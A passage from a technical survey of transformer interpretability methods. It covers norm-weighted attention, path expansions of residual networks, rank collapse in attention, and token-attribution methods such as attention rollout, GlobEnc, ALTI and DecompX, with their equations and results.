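If 90% of the attention weight goes to a token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and the rest to tokens whose vectors have length 4, the output has length at most 0.49. The residual connection then passes on the hidden state nearly unchanged.

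Brunner and colleagues had come close to this explanation. When they subtracted the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, the separator's peak in the middle layers disappeared. The simplest example of a weight without effect is the weight on a token with $f(x) = 0$. But Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that the subtraction changes nothing in short passages and only detects whether weight cancels out completely. It therefore cannot measure how much a token contributes when its vector is short but not zero.

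Norms also depend on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues rebuilt BERT's training data to count its words and ranked them from most to least frequent. The rank correlation between a word's position in this list and its average norm was 0.75, so rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors. For attention weights the correlation was 0.06. The period, the comma and the two special tokens are all among the 50 most frequent items and could have produced this result by themselves. Without them, the correlation was still 0.69 for norms and rose to 0.28 for attention weights. BERT therefore gives less influence to common words mainly through $f$, and a study of attention weights alone would miss most of the effect. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that common words are less useful for BERT's training tasks, which is plausible, though a correlation averaged over all 144 heads can't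 confirm it.

### Word alignment in translation

The BERT results show that norms and weights differ, but not that norms are the better guide. Testing that requires a task with known answers, so Kobayashi and colleagues chose word alignment, which means finding the source word that corresponds to each word of a translation. They trained German–English transformers with six layers and four heads per layer, and examined attention from the English side to the German sentence. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the largest norm, and compared the resulting alignments with ones made by people.

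At each step the model takes in one English word and predicts the next, so attention at that step could relate to either word, and Kobayashi and colleagues tried both. The table gives alignment error rates in percent (lower is better), averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Aligning the predicted word | Aligning the word just taken in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, mean of all layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
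| Norms, mean of all layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, have error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 on this task. Norms beat weights in every comparison, and the best norm-based result falls between the two programs. The larger improvement, however, comes from aligning the word the model has just taken in, which lowers the best layer's error by 18 points with weights alone. Using norms lowers it by another 5. In a second model with eight heads per layer, norms made more difference (an error rate of 26.3, against 38.7 for weights), but the weight-based result varied widely between training runs.

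The cause is the same as in BERT. The end-of-sentence token attracts large weights but has short transformed vectors, so using norms removes many false matches. Norms can also help to choose a layer without human alignments. For the word just taken in, the layer with the largest average contribution had an error of 25.0, as good as the best layer. For the predicted word, the same rule gave an error of 83.0. Kobayashi and colleagues did not explain this difference. Perhaps the layer with the largest contributions works on the word just taken in, and would therefore fail to align a different one.

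### Later uses of the measure

The framework paper uses a version of norm-based analysis. Its interactive diagrams of induction heads scale each attention weight by the length of the value vector, and Elhage and colleagues note that Kobayashi and colleagues had also recently introduced this approach. Both groups had the same reason for using it, since an induction head with nothing to copy attends to the first token, whose value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues measure the value vector before applying the output matrix, so their version leaves out part of $f$.

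Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, applied the measure to human reading. Some psychologists think readers slow down when they must retrieve earlier words from memory, and transformer attention is a rough model of this retrieval. Oh and Schuler calculated how widely attention in the top layer of GPT-2 Small spreads over the preceding words, and how much it shifts from one word to the next. They tested whether these quantities predict reading times beyond surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is under the model. The reading times came from two datasets, one of 181 people reading stories one word at a time and the other of the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials.

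The shifts in attention generally predicted reading times better than the spread did. In the first dataset, an increase of one standard deviation in the shift was associated with reading times up to 6.59 milliseconds longer per word, compared with 2.82 for surprisal. In the eye-movement data, surprisal had the larger effect, at 3.81 milliseconds compared with at most 1.05 for the shift. Weighting attention by norms improved the predictions further. Oh and Schuler had expected this because GPT-2 also puts much of its attention on a special token with a very short value vector. The improvement is evidence that norms remove noise from attention weights, but it does not test whether they identify the words that GPT-2 relies on.

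Others have used the measure to detect hallucinations, statements that a model makes up. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) multiplies attention weights by $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ to get features for a detector. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the length of value vectors to separate tokens that receive a lot of attention but have little influence from those that can dominate a head's output.

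### Direction and cancellation

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction, so norms can be large even when the tokens' contributions mostly cancel. If two tokens contribute (5, 0) and (−5, 1), both norms are at least 5, but the head's output is (0, 1), which has no component in the first token's direction. For a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add up each token's vectors from all the heads before measuring the norm, which accounts for cancellation between heads but not between different tokens.

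Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how far each token's vector extends along the head's output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot a_{ij} f(x_j)}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert y_i \rVert}\, \cos\big(y_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

These contributions add up to 1, and a token whose transformed vector points against the output has a negative contribution. In the example with the separator and the verb, the separator contributes 0.2 and the verb 0.8, while their attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

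To compare the measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by each one in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then set the transformed vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. If a measure is good, removing the tokens it ranks highest should do great damage, and removing those it ranks lowest should do little. Raw attention weights did worst, norms did better, and contributions that include direction did best at every rate of removal.

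This test excluded tokens like the separator, so norms must carry some information about ordinary words too. This is a little surprising, because *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, apart from the first token, the value vectors within a head have nearly the same length. The output matrix may explain both results, since it can stretch value vectors of equal length by different amounts.

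The direction of a default token's vector also complicates the idea that a head does nothing when it attends to that token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, so it cancels part of what many weakly attended tokens would otherwise add. This makes the head's output smaller than it would be if the first token contributed nothing. BERT's separator might have the same effect, but the norms that Kobayashi and colleagues measured would be the same either way.

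Even contributions that include direction don't measure the effect on the model's prediction. If the sign of a head's output matrix is reversed, every $f(x_j)$ and the head's output point the opposite way, but all the norms and all the contributions within that head stay the same. Yet a head that directly raised a word's logit before the change now lowers it.

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the singular values of $W_{OV}$, the matrix in $f(x)$, which measure how much it stretches vectors. Finding out which words a head makes more likely requires mapping $f(x)$ to the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues did this by placing the same matrix between the embedding and unembedding matrices, and they computed the eigenvalues of the product, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, as a head that copies words should do. By this test, 10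 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which matched what they saw when they inspected the weights. They warned that the test is not conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

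## Residual networks as sums of paths

One token's contribution through one head is the vector $a_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$. In any layer after the first, $x_j$ is a sum of what earlier layers produced. Substituting that sum at each layer gives a set of paths from input to output. Vision researchers worked this out in 2016 for residual networks, which are image classifiers with the same residual (skip) connections as the transformer.

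### Eight routes through three blocks

Each block of a residual network adds the output of a module $f_i$ to its own input, so $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expanded three blocks:

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

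At every block the data can go through the module or skip it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and $2^n$ paths for $n$ blocks. Yet the formula has only four terms. The modules are non-linear, so one can't split $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ into a part for each path. If $f_2$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the inputs 3 and −2 give 1 together, but 3 and 0 separately. A true sum over eight paths requires every module to be a matrix:

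$$(I + A_3)(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_2A_1 + A_3A_1 + A_3A_2 + A_3A_2A_1$$

In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) note that the number of terms in an ordinary residual network grows linearly with depth, whereas the exponential expansion holds only for linear networks and for gradients.

Veit and colleagues tested whether the paths depend on one another. They trained a network with 54 blocks (110 layers) to classify small photographs, then deleted single modules without retraining. Deleting one removes half of the $2^{54}$ paths, but accuracy hardly changed, except at the few blocks that shrink the image. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Error also rose smoothly as they deleted more modules or shuffled their order, as it does when an ensemble (a group of models that vote)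 loses members. Deleting ten modules still raised the error from about 6% to around 20%.

The sum over paths is exact for gradients. By the chain rule, the derivative of the network is a product of factors $I + J_i$, where $J_i$ is the derivative of module $i$ at its forward-pass values, and this product expands like the one above. To measure the gradient along a path of length $k$, Veit and colleagues ran the whole network forward, then sent the gradient back through only $k$ randomly chosen modules. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with $k$. More than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 modules, but almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

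They got this figure by multiplying the number of paths of each length by the typical size of their gradients, which ignores any cancellation between paths. A second experiment avoids this problem and indicates that long paths aren't necessary for training. They trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 modules at a time, so that paths averaged 11.5 modules, and it reached an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training.

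*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers further support for the ensemble reading. A 14-layer network with ten modules side by side in each block had an error of 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer networks with as many parameters. This shows that a shallow network can replace a deep one, but it doesn't establish that the deep one works like a group of shallow ones.

### Layers that refine an estimate

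The ensemble reading doesn't explain why later blocks still work when an earlier one is deleted, even though their inputs change. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that neighbouring blocks all estimate the same features and each improves the estimate a little. If one is deleted, the next block receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features, which it can still use. This also explains why blocks can be swapped.

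If that is right, the difference between a feature's value at an intermediate block and its final value should average zero. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four stages (runs of blocks with the same dimensions). The average was close to zero in the first three stages, but in the last stage the intermediate values were too low on average. The spread of the differences also shrank from block to block, but this is weak evidence because any running total tends to approach its final value as fewer terms remain to be added.

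Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more testable meaning. If a block adds a small vector $F(h)$ to the state $h$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F(h)) - \mathcal{L}(h) \approx F(h) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

Training should therefore favour blocks whose output points against the gradient, so that each block acts like a small step of gradient descent on the hidden state. In four image classifiers, the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative on average in every block, and most negative in the later ones. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing them ruined the predictions. Later blocks made small changes, which mostly corrected predictions that would otherwise have been narrowly wrong.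 Refinement therefore describes the later blocks better than it describes the whole network.

In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) built refinement into a language model by applying one transformer block repeatedly to revise the vectors at all positions. A learned rule determines when each position stops. On questions about short stories, positions took an average of 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. The design shows that repeated revision can work, but not that an ordinary transformer, with different weights in every layer, works this way. An image classifier performed poorly when Jastrzębski and colleagues simply made its blocks share weights.

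### Why pure attention loses rank

Attention is easier to expand into a sum of paths than a vision module, because a head is linear once its attention weights are given. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) used this linearity nine months before the framework paper. Cordonnier and Loukas had already merged each head's value and output matrices in 2019, and the 2021 paper stacks these merged heads in layers.

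Let $X$ hold one token vector per row, let $P_h$ be head $h$'s table of attention weights, and let $W_h$ be its merged value and output matrix. Leaving out biases, which only add the same vector to every token, a layer of pure attention outputs $\sum_h P_h X W_h$. Feeding this into a second layer gives

$$X^2 = \sum_{h_1, h_2} P_{h_2} P_{h_1} \, X \, W_{h_1} W_{h_2}$$

Each term is a path through one head per layer, so $L$ layers of $H$ heads have $H^L$ paths. The matrices on the left mix tokens and depend on the text, while those on the right change each token's vector separately and are fixed after training.

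Dong and colleagues then proved that stacking such layers can make all the tokens alike. Let $r$ measure how far the rows of $X$ are from being identical. If they are identical, the matrix has rank 1 at most, and the model can no longer tell the positions apart. The proof rests on three observations:

- The scores that decide attention multiply one token's vector by another's. The part of the scores that makes tokens attend differently from one another is therefore proportional to $r^2$, and everything else drops out in the softmax.
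- When $r$ is small, all tokens attend in nearly the same way, and the rows of $P_h$ differ only by an amount of order $r^2$.
- These small differences are applied to vectors that themselves differ only by $r$, so the outputs differ by about $r^3$.

One layer thus gives $r_{\text{new}} \le c\,r^3$, and $L$ layers give

$$r_L \le c^{(3^L - 1)/2}\, r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

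where $d_h$ is the length of a key and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the heads' query-key and output-value maps multiplied together. With $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007 after three layers. The exponent itself grows exponentially with depth, hence the phrase "doubly exponentially" in the paper's full title.

The guarantee holds only if the tokens start out fairly similar. With $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 2$, the bound grows from layer to layer, so it does not guarantee collapse. For a model with BERT-base's 12 heads and keys of length 64, $c$ is below 1 only if $\beta$ is below about 0.17. But Dong and colleagues found that collapse happens far more widely than the theorem guarantees. In one experiment, they trained a single layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without skip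 connections or a feed-forward layer, the two points converged, though this was barely visible in a layer with 128 hidden dimensions.

### What prevents the collapse

Skip connections let the input bypass any layer. Dong and colleagues represent this by adding a head 0 that leaves its input unchanged, with $P_0 = I$ and $W_0 = I$. There are then $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths through exactly $l$ of the other heads, and one path skips every layer and outputs the original input. When they removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens in all three quickly became nearly identical, both before and after training.

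The theory for this case is much weaker than the theorem on pure attention. Dong and colleagues proved only that some choices of weights prevent collapse, and their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention does nothing. They left a useful lower bound as an open problem.

According to the bound, feed-forward layers slow the collapse. They introduce a factor $\lambda$, which measures how strongly such a layer can magnify differences between its inputs. A larger $\lambda$ also makes the model more sensitive to small changes in its input. In the three pretrained models, feed-forward layers did not seem to help once the skip connections were removed, but Dong and colleagues cautioned that this test gave those layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

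They also concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, but later work corrected this. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved that attention with normalisation can settle into states of any rank from one to full with some value matrices, though it still collapses with others. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) shows that normalisation leaves rank exactly unchanged under certain assumptions. The two results are compatible because rescaling each token can affect where the tokens end up after many steps without changing the rank at any one step. Wu and colleagues also extended the collapse result to GPT-style models, in which tokens attend only backwards.

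### The two expansions side by side

For two layers of attention with skip connections, the paths of Dong and colleagues match those of Elhage and colleagues one for one. The table shows both with tokens as rows. The matrix $t$ encodes which vocabulary token is at each position, and $E$ and $U$ are the embedding and unembedding matrices, so $X = tE$.

| Path | Dong and colleagues | Elhage and colleagues |
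|---|---|---|
| Skips both layers | $X$ | $tEU$ |
| Through one head | $P_h X W_h$ | $P_h\, tE\, W_h U$ |
| Through two heads | $P_{h_2}P_{h_1} X W_{h_1}W_{h_2}$ | $P_{h_2}P_{h_1}\, tE\, W_{h_1}W_{h_2} U$ |

Elhage and colleagues cite the earlier derivation and mention head number 0 in an appendix, where they call it an "identity attention head". They preferred to keep the skip connection as a separate term because it behaves differently from a real head.

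Dong and colleagues needed only the sizes of the matrices to prove their bound, which holds for any weights within those limits. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know what particular trained weights do, so they included the matrices $E$ and $U$ at the two ends. With a vocabulary at both ends, they could read $E W_h U$ as a table of token pairs.

They also expanded the attention scores, which has no counterpart in the earlier paper. Writing the vector that reaches a second-layer head as $x_i = e_i + o_i$, where $e_i$ is the embedding and $o_i$ the sum of the first-layer heads' outputs, gives

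$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j + o_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + o_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j$$

Induction heads depend on the term $e_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j$. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head matches the current token against this copied information, so it attends to whatever followed that token earlier in the sequence.

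Dong and colleagues also trained small models to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outermost points of a set, then made predictions from randomly chosen paths of a single length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues concluded that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. But a short path is not the same as a shallow network, because $P_h$ in a later layer depends on everything the earlier layers computed. For example, an induction head's effect on the logits counts as a path through one head, although no one-layer model can compute its attention pattern.

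### Fixed attention patterns and the limits of the sum

Elhage and colleagues had their own way of comparing paths by length, which extends their thought experiment of freezing the attention weights:

1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights, save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
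3. Run it again with the same weights, save each head's new output, and add the output saved in the previous run. This lets in the paths through one head.
4. Repeat to let in paths through two heads, then three, and so on.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much paths of each additional length contribute. In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, paths through two heads contributed little, and paths through a single second-layer head mattered most. This resembles Dong and colleagues' short-path result, but Elhage and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion. Their method holds attention fixed, so it doesn't measure how much earlier heads matter through their effect on where later heads attend. They expected paths through several heads to matter more in larger models.

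With attention weights frozen, the sum over paths correctly divides up the output for the given text, but it can be badly wrong about a changed text. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token that would add 1 to some logit at full attention, and the rest to a token that adds nothing. If a different word replaces the first token and would add 2 at full attention, the frozen sum predicts a contribution of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. But if the new word attracts only 0.1 of the attention, the real contribution is 0.2. The layer normalisation divisor must also be frozen, and because it differs from layer to layer, Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different layers are hard to compare.

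The number of paths is a more practical obstacle. BERT-base has twelve layers of twelve heads, which gives $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, even without the feed-forward layers. Only 144 of them pass through exactly one head, and 38% pass through a head in every layer. Nobody can examine the paths one by one, so the expansion helps only if a few of them dominate or if one can measure them in groups, as the freezing procedure does.

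Feed-forward layers break the sum altogether, for the same reason as the modules of a vision network. One can still expand the input to a neuron into paths from the tokens, and the neurons of the last layer affect the logits linearly, apart from the final normalisation. But the neuron's own function is non-linear, so every path has to stop there and a new one begin. Chen and colleagues continue the paths through the non-linear functions by approximating each function separately around each of its inputs, as in a Taylor series. This yields $2^L$ paths for $L$ blocks plus a remainder, which doesn't generally vanish however many terms one adds to the series. They therefore describe the result as a way of rewriting the network, not as an approximation to it.

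## Following each token's contribution through whole layers

One way to measure trillions of paths is to group them by the input token where they start. Each position in a 20-token text then has only 20 contributions to examine. Between 2020 and 2023, academic researchers developed several methods for this. The first used only attention weights. Later methods gradually added the model's other components and had to decide how to divide up the nonlinear ones.

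### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout. They average the heads of each layer into one table of attention weights $W$. The residual connection also adds each token's vector to the result, so they add the identity matrix and halve the total to keep each row's sum at 1:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

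Row $i$ of $R$ gives the share of position $i$'s final vector that rollout assigns to each input token. Take two tokens and two layers:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

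$$R = A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & 0.52 \\ 0.36 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first position ends up with 0.52 from the second token. Of this, 0.28 moved over in the first layer and remained at that position through the second (0.7 × 0.4), and 0.24 moved over in the second layer (0.3 × 0.8).

Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant, attention flow, which treats the entries of $A_l$ as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, the first position can receive 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 from the second token and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 from the first. These are maximum amounts rather than shares, so they need not add up to 1.

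Unlike the path expansion of Dong and colleagues, rollout averages the attention tables over heads and leaves out the value-output matrices. It would be exact if every head copied vectors unchanged and the model had no normalisation or feed-forward layers.

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for raw attention weights. But when they used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, none of the three had a correlation above 0.14 with gradients.

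*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that this evaluation compared rollout only with raw attention and used no benchmark with relevance labels independent of the model. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because such labels can only test whether an explanation looks right to people, not whether it describes what the model did.

### Making layer normalisation linear

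Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured each contribution in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They extended their norm-based analysis from attention to BERT's whole attention block, which also includes the residual connection and the normalisation after it.

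The output of attention is already a sum with one vector per token, and the residual connection adds another vector to the token's own term. That leaves the normalisation. Let its input be $y = \sum_j y_j$, with one term per token. The mean $m$ of a vector's entries is linear, so $m(y) = \sum_j m(y_j)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \gamma \odot \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} + \beta = \sum_j \gamma \odot \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} + \beta$$

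Every term is divided by $s(y)$, the standard deviation of the whole sum, and not by its own. With that number taken from the actual run, the equation is exact. One can also write it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{1}{s(y)}\, L\,y + \beta, \qquad L = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The matrix $L$ is the same for every input, and only the scale $s(y)$ changes.

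Suppose one token contributes (4, 0) and another (0, 2), with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Their sum (4, 2) has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so the normalised vector is (1, −1). The formula splits it into (2, −2) and (−1, 1). This split applies only to this input. If the second token had contributed nothing, the input would have been (4, 0), with standard deviation 2, and the normalised vector would again have been (1, −1), not (2, −2).

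Elhage and colleagues used the same algebra three months later. They pointed out that subtracting the mean only removes one fixed direction, so everything except the division can be multiplied into the weights of the next layer. They treated the division as a variable reweighting of all the paths through that layer. Multiplying a path's contribution by a positive number does not change which tokens it favours, so they could study the weights without running the model. Kobayashi and colleagues needed the actual scale because they wanted to measure contributions in particular texts.

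### How little each attention block mixes

With the block's output written as a sum, Kobayashi and colleagues compared the part that comes from other tokens with the part that comes from the token's own vector, through either the residual connection or attention to itself:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{others}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{others}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

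They computed this mixing ratio for BERT-base on the same Wikipedia passages as before, adding one component at a time.

| Included in the measure | Average mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Norms of the transformed vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with the residual fixed at half | 48.6% |
| Norms, with the actual residual | 22.3% |
| Norms, residual and normalisation | 18.8% |

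So about four fifths of what leaves an attention block, measured by length, was already at that position. RoBERTa-base, a BERT-like model with a different training recipe, has a ratio of 16.2%. Attention contributes little partly because its value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors, and partly because large weights often fall on tokens with short transformed vectors. The normalisation's learned weights $\gamma$ then reduce attention's share further. Larger models mix less in each block (15% in BERT-large, compared with 37% in BERT-tiny), but they have more blocks.

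The ratio is higher for masked tokens, which BERT must predict from context. For these it is 19% to 30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15% to 20% for tokens overall. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low ratio also explains why Michel and colleagues, among others, could disable so many heads with little loss in performance. That may be part of the reason, but a short vector can still determine a prediction if it points in the right direction.

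Small amounts of mixing also add up. If a position keeps 81.2% of its vector in each of twelve blocks, multiplying the shares as rollout does leaves 8% of the original. With rollout's own assumption of about half per block, less than 0.03% would remain. This calculation is rough because it ignores feed-forward layers and anything that leaves a position and later returns. But it shows why a token's own residual differs from its original word. By the sixth layer, the vector that the residual connection preserves contains context from the previous five layers.

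### Four terms for one embedding

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, measured how much of the original word is left at the end. They divided BERT's hidden state by type of component instead of by token:

$$e_t = i_t + h_t + f_t + c_t$$

The terms come from the input embedding, all the attention layers, all the feed-forward layers and all the biases. Each one passes through every normalisation above it. With $g_\lambda$ for the learned weights and $s_{\lambda,t}$ for the recorded scale of normalisation $\lambda$, the input term is

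$$i_t = \frac{g_1 \odot g_2 \odot \cdots \odot g_\Lambda}{s_{1,t}\, s_{2,t} \cdots s_{\Lambda,t}} \odot x_{0,t}$$

where $\Lambda$ is 24 for BERT-base. The four terms add up to the real hidden state to within one part in ten million. Mickus and colleagues did not have to divide the feed-forward layers' non-linear function, since they took each layer's output as a whole.

They measured a term's share as $e_t \cdot t_t / \lVert e_t \rVert^2$, where $t_t$ is the term. On speeches from the European Parliament, the input term dominated at first but fell to 4.5% in the last layer. Attention's average share stayed at or below 30% in every layer, while feed-forward layers had at least 40% in most. The biases made up to 23% of the final vector. These results are compatible with the low mixing ratio, because the part that an attention block preserves includes the output of earlier feed-forward layers.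 Cunningham and Muça Cirone applied the same formula to single tokens four years later.

A large share does not mean that a term is useful by itself. Mickus and colleagues had BERT's output layer predict the masked words from some of the terms alone:

| Terms | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.4% |
| Biases | 4.4% |
| Attention | 39.6% |
| Feed-forward and biases | 48.8% |
| All four | 57.3% |

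The feed-forward term without the biases was useless to BERT's output layer, but a new classifier trained on that term alone was right 53.8% of the time. The term therefore contained relevant information, but BERT's output layer works only when the terms are added together. On a different task, identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, the attention term alone was slightly more accurate than the full vector (66.7% compared with 66.0%).

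Mickus and colleagues also checked whether a linear map could replace each feed-forward layer, which would have let them trace that term back to the input as well. The linear maps left 30% to 60% of the variance in the layers' outputs unexplained, depending on the layer.

### From one layer to the whole model

In 2022 two groups combined Kobayashi and colleagues' vectors with rollout's multiplication. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) also included BERT's second residual connection and second normalisation in the analysis. They left out the feed-forward layer, except for its effect on the recorded scale. They then reduced each vector to its length and multiplied the resulting tables across layers.

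To see what each component added, Modarressi and colleagues compared the scores with a gradient-based measure of how much each word mattered for the sentiment of film reviews. Scores from norms alone had a rank correlation of 0.44 with this measure. Including the residual connection raised the correlation to 0.73, but then adding only the first of the two normalisations lowered it to −0.21. With both normalisations it was 0.77. They found that a few dimensions have extreme weights in both normalisations, in opposite directions, and suspect that the two partly cancel.

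Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, went only as far as the first normalisation but replaced the norms. They objected that a norm ignores direction and that squaring gives too much influence to a few dimensions with very large values. Their method, ALTI, scores a token's vector $T_i(x_j)$ by how close it comes to the block's output $y_i$:

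$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Like rollout, ALTI then multiplies the tables of scores.

A score is faithful if it reflects what the model's prediction depended on. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by deleting the highest-ranked words, which should make the predicted class much less probable, and by keeping only those words, which should barely change the probability. For BERT on film reviews, deleting the words lowered the probability by 0.317 on average with ALTI's ranking, 0.174 with GlobEnc's and 0.074 with rollout's. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.044, 0.125 and 0.270, respectively.

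Most of ALTI's improvement comes from measuring closeness instead of norms. Even with ordinary Euclidean distance, its ranking lowered the probability by 0.300, compared with 0.134 for plain norms. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, so the problem that GlobEnc fixed by including it may have come partly from using norms.

### Carrying vectors instead of scores

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each vector to a number before moving to the next layer, so they lose its direction. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (0, 1) to a position, the norms of these vectors give the first token a share of 75%. But if the next layer's map uses only the second entry, its output comes entirely from the second token.

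Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoided this by keeping a separate vector for every input token at every position, $x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$, and sending each one through the whole model. With the attention weights held at their actual values, attention is linear:

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h \, W_{OV}^h \, x_{j \leftarrow k}$$

The normalisations again use their recorded scales. For a feed-forward neuron with total input $z = \sum_k z_k$, DecompX replaces the non-linear function $f$ with a straight line through the origin and the actual output:

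$$f(z) = \sum_k \theta z_k, \qquad \theta = \frac{f(z)}{z}$$

The same steps work for the final classifier, so each token receives a positive or negative share of each class's score, and the shares add up exactly to that score.

Modarressi and colleagues tested word rankings by masking the highest-ranked words in film reviews. A more faithful ranking should cause larger drops in BERT's accuracy and in the probability of its predicted class. The test included integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients along a straight line from an empty input to the real one.

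| Method | Feed-forward layers | Passed between layers | Accuracy after masking | Loss of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | Left out | Scores | 67.1% | 0.307 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward | Included | Scores | 64.9% | 0.326 |
| Integrated gradients | Included | Gradients | 64.5% | 0.340 |
| ALTI | Left out | Scores | 57.7% | 0.416 |
| DecompX | Included | Vectors | 40.8% | 0.627 |

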